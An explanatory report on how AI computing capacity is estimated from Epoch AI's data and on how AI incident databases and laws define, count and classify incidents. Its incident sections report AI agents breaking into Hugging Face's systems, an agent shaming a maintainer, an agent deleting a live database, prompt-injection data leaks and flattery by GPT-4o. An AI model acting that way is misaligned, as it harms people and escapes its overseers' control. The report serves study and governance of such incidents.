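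To use the second formula, Epoch needs to know the type of chip, which satellite images can't show. It generally infers the type from who owns the chips and what that company was buying about three months earlier. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. The choice of chip makes a big difference, as these figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) show. The last column is calculated from the other two.

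| Chip | IT power per chip (watts) | H100e per chip | H100e in 100 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 69,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 75,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 121,000 |

Epoch's estimate of the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, fell sharply when Epoch changed its assumptions about which chips the site held. On 1 November 2026, Epoch raised the estimate from 76,000 to 97,000 H100e because of construction progress. Five days later, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, it cut the estimate to 53,000 H100e but lowered the site's power only from 199 to 197 MW. It had assumed that the site held about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The new estimate has fewer than 23,000 of those, alongside two other types of Huawei chip and 84,000 of Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia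 weakened to comply with US export controls. A chart that saved each day's value would show rapid growth and then a sharp fall, although Huawei had probably not removed anything.

Chip makers' figures can mislead by a factor of two. Nvidia's data sheets normally quote speeds "with sparsity", a technique that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the headline number, but most uses can't take advantage of it. Chip counts can also be ambiguous. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, but people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 B200s. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a total of 6 million Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales points out that he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each package, so the comparable number was 3 million.

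The database also gives each site's capital cost, which Epoch AI calculates by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever chips the site uses. A chart of costs therefore shows essentially the same information as the power chart and is not separate evidence.

### A worked example for 100 MW

Suppose a company announces a 100 MW data centre full of H100s. Each H100 needs 1,275 watts of server power, and multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 1,453 watts of IT power. The number of chips then depends on what the company meant by 100 MW:

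| Meaning of "100 MW" | IT power | H100s supported |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power, peak PUE of 1.4 | 71 MW | 49,000 |
| Facility power, peak PUE of 1.2 | 83 MW | 57,000 |
| IT power | 100 MW | 69,000 |

An analyst who mistakes facility power for IT power will overstate the number of chips by 20% at an efficient site and by 40% at a typical one. News reports often give a figure in megawatts without specifying which of the two it is, and dashboards can add a third measure. The power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cover only the rated power of the chips, and a working data centre draws roughly twice as much. The same chips could therefore appear as 50 MW in one Epoch dataset and about 100 MW of facility power in another.

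### Planned and operating capacity

A data centre opens in stages, often over several years, but announcements usually give its final size. Epoch's database records current and projected capacity separately, and includes a planned site only if construction has begun and the site has a significant chance of completion. Wuhu's projected capacity is 151,000 H100e, nearly three times its current capacity.

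Projections depend on more guesses. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e. The revision also listed Meta as the chip owner for the first time, marked "speculative". Epoch recorded no change in the site's projected power, so it probably made the cut because the new guess about the owner changed which chips it expected the site to use.

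Companies can report construction progress before it happens. Khazna, a data-centre developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that a 100 MW site in Ajman would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete. Satellite images reviewed by the Federation of American Scientists showed that the foundations were unfinished in early April and that the steel was nearing completion around August. By then, Khazna had also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. It may have meant something different by "steel structures". The comparison supports the use of satellite images, but it isn't an independent review of Epoch because the researcher who made it had worked on Epoch's database.

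Epoch's own forecasts can slip too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Abilene would reach 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. Epoch's change log puts the site at 618 MW on 28 October and 824 MW on 1 November, but these figures are for IT power, because Epoch has changed its headline measure since the launch. For an earlier stage of the site, Epoch lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.4. At that ratio, Abilene's facility power rose from about 865 to 1,150 MW, passing 1 GW around the start of November, three to four months later than forecast. A reader who missed the change of measure would wrongly conclude that the site was still below 1 GW.

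### How much of the world's compute the database covers

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It calculates this by comparing the total capacity of the sites in the database with an estimate of world capacity based on chip sales. At 46% coverage, the world total is 2.2 times the database total, but the 90% interval gives a range of 1.3 to 3.3 times.

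The covered sites are not a representative sample. Epoch looks for large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it probably misses many below 100 MW. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States, although it accepts smaller sites elsewhere to improve the balance. A country's share of the database could therefore differ greatly from its share of the world's AI chips.

Coverage has also grown quickly. At launch, the database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, and about 15% of global capacity. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity. Comparing the totals from those two dates would mix new construction with existing sites that Epoch added after launch. A fixed set of sites, tracked through the dated timeline that Epoch keeps for each one, gives a better measure of growth.

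### Sold, owned, rented and used

The estimate of worldwide sales also has errors, because chip makers do not regularly publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI takes the company's revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip types using executives' comments to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price per chip. This method gave an estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell chips sold outside China up to October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million given by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

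For the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, Epoch's model gave 4.3 million chips against Huang's 4 million. Epoch estimated higher revenue than Huang, about $126 billion against $100 billion, but it also assumed higher prices than the $25,000 per chip that Huang's numbers imply, so the two differences largely cancelled out in the chip count. Huang's figures may have been heavily rounded.

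Sales figures include chips that are not yet running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. About 16 million of those were operating by then if chips take three months to start running, or about 12 million if they take six. The delay has a large effect because sales are growing fast, so recent deliveries make up a large part of the total.

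The company that owns a chip may not be the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent most of their computing from cloud companies. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company in its data on owners, so a chart of the largest owners would barely show either developer. Adding a dataset on owners to one on users would count many chips twice, because chips that Google rents to Anthropic, for example, would appear under both companies. Epoch AI's ownership estimates for China leave out smuggled chips.

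Estimating how many chips Google DeepMind uses from how many Google owns takes a lot of guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and 69% of that, or 3.4 million, was operating. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI computing went to its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half, mostly to run Google's Gemini models for business customers, and 57% of the other half. That comes to 46% of the operating chips, or 1.58 million H100e. The two guessed shares are the weakest part of the estimate, and plausible values for them would put DeepMind anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of Google's total.

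The user of a site can also change. In May 2026, SpaceX, which acquired xAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with roughly 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic, a rival AI developer. Anyone who still counts that site towards xAI is attributing the chips to the wrong developer. Such deals are often secret. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of the 96 sites in its database but a user for only 71, and it marks some of those names as speculative.

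### Ranking the laboratories

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave these estimates of the computing capacity that five developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
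| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company filings and data on its sites |

OpenAI has the highest median estimate, but its interval lies entirely inside DeepMind's. If the two errors were independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there would be about a 40% chance that DeepMind was ahead. A dashboard that showed only the order would hide this uncertainty. SpaceXAI is probably fifth, although its figure is 635,000 H100e in the documentation published with these estimates and 615,000 in the announcement.

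The order of two companies can be clear even when their intervals overlap. Anthropic's interval overlaps OpenAI's, yet Epoch thinks Anthropic was almost certainly well behind, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. Estimates can also share an error. If Epoch has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, for example, its figures for every company that buys from Nvidia will be too high, and their order may not change.

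OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the five because OpenAI is the only one of these developers to have published its power capacity over time, including 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI checked the power-based estimate by dividing OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by the going rental price of chips, and got 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

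Even this estimate depends on whether OpenAI meant IT power or facility power, which it did not specify. Epoch puts a 90% chance on IT power, partly because facility power could leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e, which seems too low given its spending. That figure would put OpenAI below the medians for DeepMind and Anthropic.

The figure for Anthropic comes from a less direct source, a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, and it gives a wider interval for Anthropic's capacity than for OpenAI's.

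The rows also use slightly different definitions. Anthropic pays for the computing used when cloud companies sell access to its models, so Epoch counts it in Anthropic's total. Microsoft paid for the computing used in its own sales of OpenAI's models, and Epoch thinks OpenAI's figure probably leaves it out. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, or 430,000 H100e, which is more than twice the gap between OpenAI and DeepMind.

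### How the unit changes the trend

OpenAI reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, a 9.5-fold increase in two years. Epoch AI's H100e figures for the same chips rose from 103,000 to 1.74 million, or about 17-fold. H100e grew faster because OpenAI was adding newer chips that do more computing per watt. A GB200, for example, delivers about 1.8 times as many H100e per watt as an H100. An electricity planner needs the figures in gigawatts, but H100e is a better guide to how much AI research OpenAI could do.

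The starting figure of 0.2 GW is also uncertain. OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true value could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, and power could have grown by a factor of about 7.6 to 12.7.

Computing performance and power also diverge over a longer period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5 times a year, while their power needs doubled every 13 months, or grew about 1.9 times a year. The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking of sites. In early November 2026, the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100e against 1,019,000).

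H100e counts only peak arithmetic speed. When a model answers users, the chips often spend much of their time moving data, so memory and the connections between chips can matter as much as arithmetic speed. Operators can also get more performance from the same hardware by arranging it differently. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia system that gives the most memory-intensive work to one group of chips and the most arithmetic-intensive work to another. This makes much fuller use of the chips but leaves the system's H100e unchanged. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that compares chips on memory and communication as well as speed, so it should be more suitable than H100e for questions about serving users.

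## Deciding what counts as an incident

People don't agree on what counts as an AI incident. They do agree on what a chip is, even if Epoch AI's estimate of how many a building holds can be wrong. Any count of incidents depends on rules about which events to include and how to separate one event from the next, and these rules differ between databases and between laws.

### How an editor decides

The AI Incident Database publishes the rules its editors follow. The current version, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The harm only has to be alleged because the database records what public sources claim without judging whether the claims are true.

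Suppose a newspaper reports that a law firm filed a court motion containing citations that an AI tool had made up. The editor first asks whether this is a specific event, with a known setting and someone affected. The filing meets that test. A forecast, a general criticism of legal chatbots, or a paper showing that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack does not. The editor would record the paper as an issue, the database's term for a harm that has not yet occurred or become known.

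Next, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system doesn't have to be the main cause. But if a company leaks employee data gathered for an AI project because ordinary access controls failed, the database excludes the event. The source must also establish that AI was involved. Editors may not infer the developer from the style of an image or from which tools are popular, so a count of incidents by developer leaves out events whose sources don't name one.

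The harm can be modest. The invented citations count once the firm files them, because they burden the court and the other side, but they usually wouldn't count if a lawyer had caught them in a private draft. Even a short-lived injury to someone's reputation may count. A chatbot outage doesn't count, even if thousands of users complain, unless it has serious consequences such as interrupting emergency care.

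A near harm is an event in which something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. An event usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The database therefore contains little evidence of how often such safeguards succeed.

Finally, the editor searches for an existing record of the same event and, if there is none, writes one with a description of about 500 characters and a date. The date should be when the harm occurred, which here is the day the firm filed the motion. If nobody knows that date, the editor can use the date of a lawsuit or investigation or, failing that, the date of the first public report of harm. These rules are defaults, and an editor can depart from them when they would make a record less accurate or less fair.

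### One incident or many

In the AI Incident Database, a report is a source document, such as a news article or court filing, and an incident is the event it describes. One incident can have many reports. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, documents about a later investigation, lawsuit or apology go under the same incident. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the database held more than 3,000 reports on just over 750 incidents in 2024. A chart of reports would therefore have shown a total about four times as high as a chart of incidents.

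Popular products can fail many people in the same way, and editors could not write up every case. The database therefore has a category called "variant" for a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. If the system behind either event is unknown, editors normally link the two records as related instead.

A coordinated campaign, such as a series of fake videos from one group, can count as a single incident. The October 2026 guide makes explicit that an editor may also create a record for one event within the campaign if, for example, it has its own victim or consequences. Both records then add to the total, although one describes part of what the other covers.

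Some harms have no clear boundaries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families, and some of their children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended. An editor could reasonably count the scandal as one incident, which would give it the same weight in the total as a single defective court filing, or as one incident for each family.

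The rules for harms spread across society seem to have tightened. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database chose to include such cases, even when the harm might be invisible in any one person's life. Under the 2026 guide, a study of a general pattern counts as an issue unless it identifies particular events. Editors apply the new rules to new work and don't automatically revise old records, so a fall in recorded cases of this kind could reflect the rule change.

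### Other ways of finding incidents

The OECD leaves these judgements to language models. The models sort the news events, then label each article about an event, and the event gets the most common label. If one article describes actual harm and two describe only a risk, the monitor records a hazard, even if the first article had the best information. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether any of them is the same event.

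AIAAIC's curators work by hand but include more kinds of event. They cover algorithms and automation as well as AI, and record controversies alongside incidents. Their definition of an incident also includes events that only potentially cause harm. Public anger over a system that has not yet hurt anyone could therefore appear in AIAAIC's repository, while the AI Incident Database would probably file it as an issue.

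All three depend heavily on public reporting, and journalists have little reason to cover a technical failure with no dramatic victim. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, instead searched posts on X for signs of AI systems "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what their developers or users want. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

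A cheap language model, instructed to keep any doubtful cases, removed about 95% of the posts. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model from Anthropic, then scored the remaining 183,420 posts for evidence of scheming on a scale up to 9, and 895 scored 5 or more. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents. In the highest-scoring incident, an AI agent published a blog post shaming a software maintainer after he rejected its code.

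Shaffer Shane and colleagues call these 698 incidents "scheming-related", a category that includes systems that openly ignored an instruction, so it would be wrong to describe them all as scheming. The total also depends heavily on the cut-off, which was a score of 5. That score allowed for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Exactly 516 of the incidents scored 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182.

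*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) focuses on AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. It began with 602 candidate events from 17 types of source, including security advisories and academic demonstrations. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. One record describes a coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database on the software platform Replit. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no victim was documented.

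Only 184 of the registry's 487 records, or 38%, involve actual harm. Most of the others would count as issues rather than incidents in the AI Incident Database, so it is fairer to compare that database's incidents with the 184 than with all 487. Kumar and colleagues label the two groups separately. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which gives it a commercial interest in how common such failures appear.

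### Five definitions and one breach

Laws now also define certain kinds of incident, and these definitions determine what companies must report. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and New York has adopted the same definition. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare these laws with the databases and find that none of the laws defines the general term "incident".

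A recent event shows how much the definitions differ. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated the breach, reported that hundreds of agents took part. The table's last column is the author's reading of each definition, not a decision by a database or regulator.

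| Source and term | What qualifies | Reporting deadline | Are reports public? | Hugging Face breach (author's reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: "incident" | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, involving an AI system | None | Yes | Qualifies |
| OECD: "AI incident" | Actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | None | Yes, from news coverage | Probably qualifies |
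| AIAAIC: "incident" | A sudden event that becomes public, such as a disruption or crisis, and causes or could cause harm | None | Yes | Qualifies |
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No duty to publish; reports go to authorities | Doubtful |
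| California SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No; the state publishes an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Possible only under the deception clause |

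The AI Incident Database normally excludes failures that stay inside a test, but these agents reached a real company's systems. Actual unauthorised access counts as an incident under the database's guide, and this break-in would not have happened without the agents. It should count as one incident rather than hundreds because the agents took part in a single operation against one company. Under the guide, editors should not create a separate record for every post, transaction or target in a campaign, and the same reasoning applies to each agent. If part of the attack had a separate victim, an editor could add a second record. Since editors can depart from the rules, anyone citing the breach should check how each database recorded it.

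Under the OECD's definition, the breach is an incident if breaking into a company's computers counts as harm to property, which it probably does. But if most articles focused on what such agents might do next, the software could label the event a hazard. It could also record the breach more than once. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, and METR published its findings about six weeks after the break-in. The later coverage would have become a separate entry unless the duplicate check matched it to the first one. The breach meets AIAAIC's definition most easily, because it was sudden and public and even potential harm is enough.

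Only one of the EU AI Act's four kinds of serious incident requires death or harm to health. No death or injury from the breach is known, and a site that hosts AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The breach could still qualify as serious harm to property, or as a rights violation if it exposed personal data. Even then, OpenAI may not have had to report it under Article 73, which sets the deadlines in the table. That article applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, and the Act exempts much of the testing done before a system goes on sale.

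Two of the four clauses in SB 53 require death or bodily injury, and the breach appears to meet neither. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The known harm from the breach is far below those thresholds.

The fourth clause doesn't require injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A test of hacking ability is arguably not designed to make a model deceive OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. A regulator would still have to decide whether the agents had deceived the company and whether that had raised the risk of catastrophe. The event may therefore not have triggered a duty to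 report under either law, even though all three databases would probably accept it.

Statutory reporting also depends on companies noticing that something has gone wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company may not see harms that emerge slowly across many users, and officials can then learn of them only if someone affected complains.

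### Sorting by harm or by cause

Once an event is in a database, editors or software can classify it by the harm it did or by what caused it. The AI Incident Database hosts schemes of both kinds. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harms such as injury and financial loss from intangible ones. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what the system was for, how it worked and which technical fault caused the failure. Because public evidence is often incomplete, this second scheme marks each answer as known or potential.

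The Hugging Face breach would appear alongside break-ins by human hackers in a chart organized by harm, since the victim suffered much the same thing, but among failures of AI systems in a chart organized by cause. MIT's causal scheme classifies events by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional and whether they happened before or after deployment. A reviewer using it would have to decide whether a break-in that OpenAI had not planned was intentional. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, the event would also count as "pre-deployment", a label that covers only 2% of the incidents in an earlier view of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*.

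In that view, the same records look different under different schemes. By type of risk, 35% of incidents involved malicious actors. By cause, 51% were intentional. By the EU AI Act's risk levels, 38% involved systems that the Act would prohibit or treat as high-risk. Readers need to know the scheme to interpret any of these figures. Even a single scheme can mix the two approaches. Sidhu and colleagues describe MIT's list of risk types as harm-based, yet a deepfake scam falls under "malicious actors" because of who was behind it rather than the victim's financial loss.

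Causes are harder than harms to establish from public evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sends a user's private data to a stranger after reading hidden instructions. A news story can describe the leak, but several causes could have combined to produce it, including the developer's failure to filter what the agent read, the malicious web page and the agent's misunderstanding of its task. To work out which mattered, investigators would need the agent's activity logs and information about its tools, which public reports usually lack. Even developers can struggle to identify causes. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes "may have played a part".

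Classifying incidents by hand is also slow. In 2024, 214 incidents in the AI Incident Database had labels under the Georgetown scheme and 188 had labels under the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme, so a chart of technical causes would have covered only about a quarter of the database.

### Agreement between people and machines

Language models can label every record, but their accuracy is hard to judge when people disagree about the right answer. In a pilot study of 10 incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to classify each incident independently. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.56 on the EU AI Act's risk levels and only 0.31 on the severity of harm. A model can therefore match people on severity and still produce labels that another careful reader would often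 dispute.

The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus label for each rating. MIT used these labels to test eight models. Several did as well as the reviewers had on severity, type of risk and cause. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict. After MIT rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five schemes. However, MIT had used the same 10 incidents to improve the instructions, so the result may not hold for other incidents. It plans to set some incidents aside for future tests.

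MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 gave the same labels 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the cheaper Haiku 4.5. Rerunning a model as inconsistent as Haiku could change a chart. MIT intends to relabel the whole database with an updated model and instructions, so some categories may grow or shrink without any new incidents.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues ran a larger test, on 52 posts, for their scheming study. Their two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.70 with each other, and Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.77 with the reviewers' consensus. The higher score doesn't show that the model was better than a person, because the consensus was usually the average of two scores, which should be more stable than either reviewer's own and therefore easier to match. MIT's comparison has the same problem. Shaffer Shane's team also chose Opus 4.6 because it did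 best of nine models on those same 52 posts, and choosing a model this way tends to make it look slightly better than it is.

The 52 posts were chosen to include examples of each kind of behaviour, whereas only about 1 in 200 of the posts that Opus 4.6 later scored reached the cut-off. When real cases are that rare, even a low error rate can produce many false positives. If the model had wrongly passed one in a thousand of the posts that should have scored below the cut-off, about 180 of the 895 that passed would have been mistakes.

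The OECD tested the software it used until November 2024 and found it much better at detecting incidents than at identifying the type of harm. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports that the software found 90% of the incidents in a test set and that 89% of the items it flagged were real incidents, but that it identified the right type of harm only 57% of the time. The OECD has since replaced the software with language models, and its account of them gives no comparable figures. It is still using the models to relabel older entries, so a chart that breaks down its incidents by type of harm may combine labels from both methods.

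## Reading a rise in incident counts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents more broadly, also shows a steep rise. Its monthly count, in a series that starts in 2020, peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. The peak is a third higher than the average, so it matters which figure a news story quotes.

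A study of scheming by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 698 incidents on X over six months, and the Centre now publishes a monthly count through its Loss of Control Observatory. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives 158 cases for June 2026 and 306 for July. All of these counts could rise without any AI system becoming more dangerous.

### Three reasons for a higher count

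Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together: how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how much they use AI systems, and how often that use causes harm. They call the amount of use "exposure". Two of the co-authors, McGregor and Mylius, built incident trackers themselves. Their point amounts to a simple product:

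recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

The 55% rise fits many combinations of changes in use, harm per use and the share of harms recorded. Suppose the share recorded stayed the same. If use tripled, harm per use fell by almost half, but if use grew by only 20%, harm per use rose by about 30%. If neither use nor harm per use changed, a 55% larger share of harms was recorded.

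The Observatory's July figure has the same problem. Its cases come from what people choose to post on X, and most come from developers who use AI in their daily work, according to Dalmacija Danas' Croatian news report *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*. More developers may have been using AI agents in July than in June. The Hugging Face breach also happened in July, and it may have made people more willing to post about an agent that ignored instructions.

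Comparisons between products need the same care. Researchers at the news site Cybernews reviewed the AI Incident Database's entries for 2025 and found ChatGPT in 35 of them and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*. ChatGPT accounts for about half of the four products' 68 mentions, but OpenAI had roughly 60–75% of web traffic to the main AI platforms in 2024 and 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues cite. Relative to its use, ChatGPT may have appeared less often than its rivals. Most entries name no product, so I would not use either the raw counts or the comparison with traffic to rank the products by safety.

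A survey avoids part of the problem because it asks similar organisations the same question each year. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked businesses in 2024 and 2025 whether they had experienced an AI incident, and 8% said yes both times. Among those that said yes, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents seem to have become more frequent at affected firms but not more widespread, although the rise in frequency is based on a small part of the sample. Firms that used more AI in 2025 also had more chances for something to go wrong.

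### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it becomes a database entry. Two of their examples are a fatal crash involving a self-driving car and a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The table shows what would probably happen in each case.

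| Filter | What has to happen | Fatal self-driving crash | Biased credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | A death on the road is obvious | Each applicant sees one refusal but not the pattern |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | Investigators check whether the car was driving itself | Applicants may not know that a model scored them |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Police and a regulator write reports | The lender replaces the model, and nobody documents the pattern |
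| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The regulator publishes, and journalists follow | The lender has no reason to publish, and no applicant can afford to sue |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Several outlets cover it in English | There is no article to find |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A death meets any of the definitions | A general pattern may count only as an issue |

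Other harms can occur without becoming public. A biased algorithm may be exposed only through a lawsuit, and governments may suppress information about terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons.

The effects of the filters, such as detection and attribution, multiply. If each of the six let through half of the harms that reached it, only 1 in 64 would enter the database. About 1 in 4 would if each let through 80%. And if each filter let through 10% more of the harms reaching it than the year before, the database would gain 77% more entries with no change in the underlying harm, which is more than the rise from 2024 to 2025.

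The AI Incident Database relies on a small group of people for most of its submissions. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and that most of these contributors submit an article when they come across one by chance. A few keen new contributors could therefore raise the total. Stanford HAI notes that the database's coverage leans towards English-language media and high-visibility events. The OECD's monitor collects news in many languages, which should reduce the bias towards English but not the bias towards high-visibility events.

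The disclosure filter probably removes the most cases involving AI agents, since the companies that run them often hold the only records. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, September 2026) relayed a report by the news site Axios of at least tens of thousands of agent incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, so they would also fail the scope filter. But if 1% of 20,000 incidents met the AI Incident Database's definition, they would add 200 entries, more than half of its total for 2025.

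### Breaks in the series

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals, because a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. If a database always records 1% of harms, a doubling of its entries means that harms have doubled. This works only if the bias is stable, and both of the main series contain breaks.

The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes this to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. The paper was a student project for a university course, has not been peer reviewed, and does not explain what the limitation was. If that explanation is right, a chart that starts in 2022 would start from an artificially low point and make the later growth look steeper.

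Chen and colleagues also found that the press covered robots and self-driving cars heavily from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then fell, while stories about predictive policing and other uses of algorithms with broad social effects became more common. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, much of the coverage shifted to generative AI. A drop in entries about robots may therefore reflect less press coverage rather than safer robots.

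The OECD's series has a larger break in November 2024, when language models replaced an older classifier. The classifier checked single sentences for an AI incident involving two named things, such as a carmaker and its driver-assistance system, so it could easily miss an article that never named the system. The language models process a summary of the whole event and then the articles. The working definition also changed, from "unexpected or unintended" events, which might exclude a deliberate deepfake scam, to any use of AI that leads to harm.

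It is hard to say whether the change raised or lowered the count. In testing, the older classifier found 90% of incidents, and 89% of the items it flagged were correct. But the test set contained 245 incidents and only 94 other events, which its designers had picked because they resembled incidents. The two percentages imply that the classifier wrongly accepted about 27 of those 94. In practice, the monitor processes around 1,000 AI-related events a day, and very few are incidents. Most of the others are easier to reject than the test examples, but there are so many that false alarms could have made up much more than 11% of the old entries. Running both methods on the same few months of news would show how much the change raised or lowered the count.

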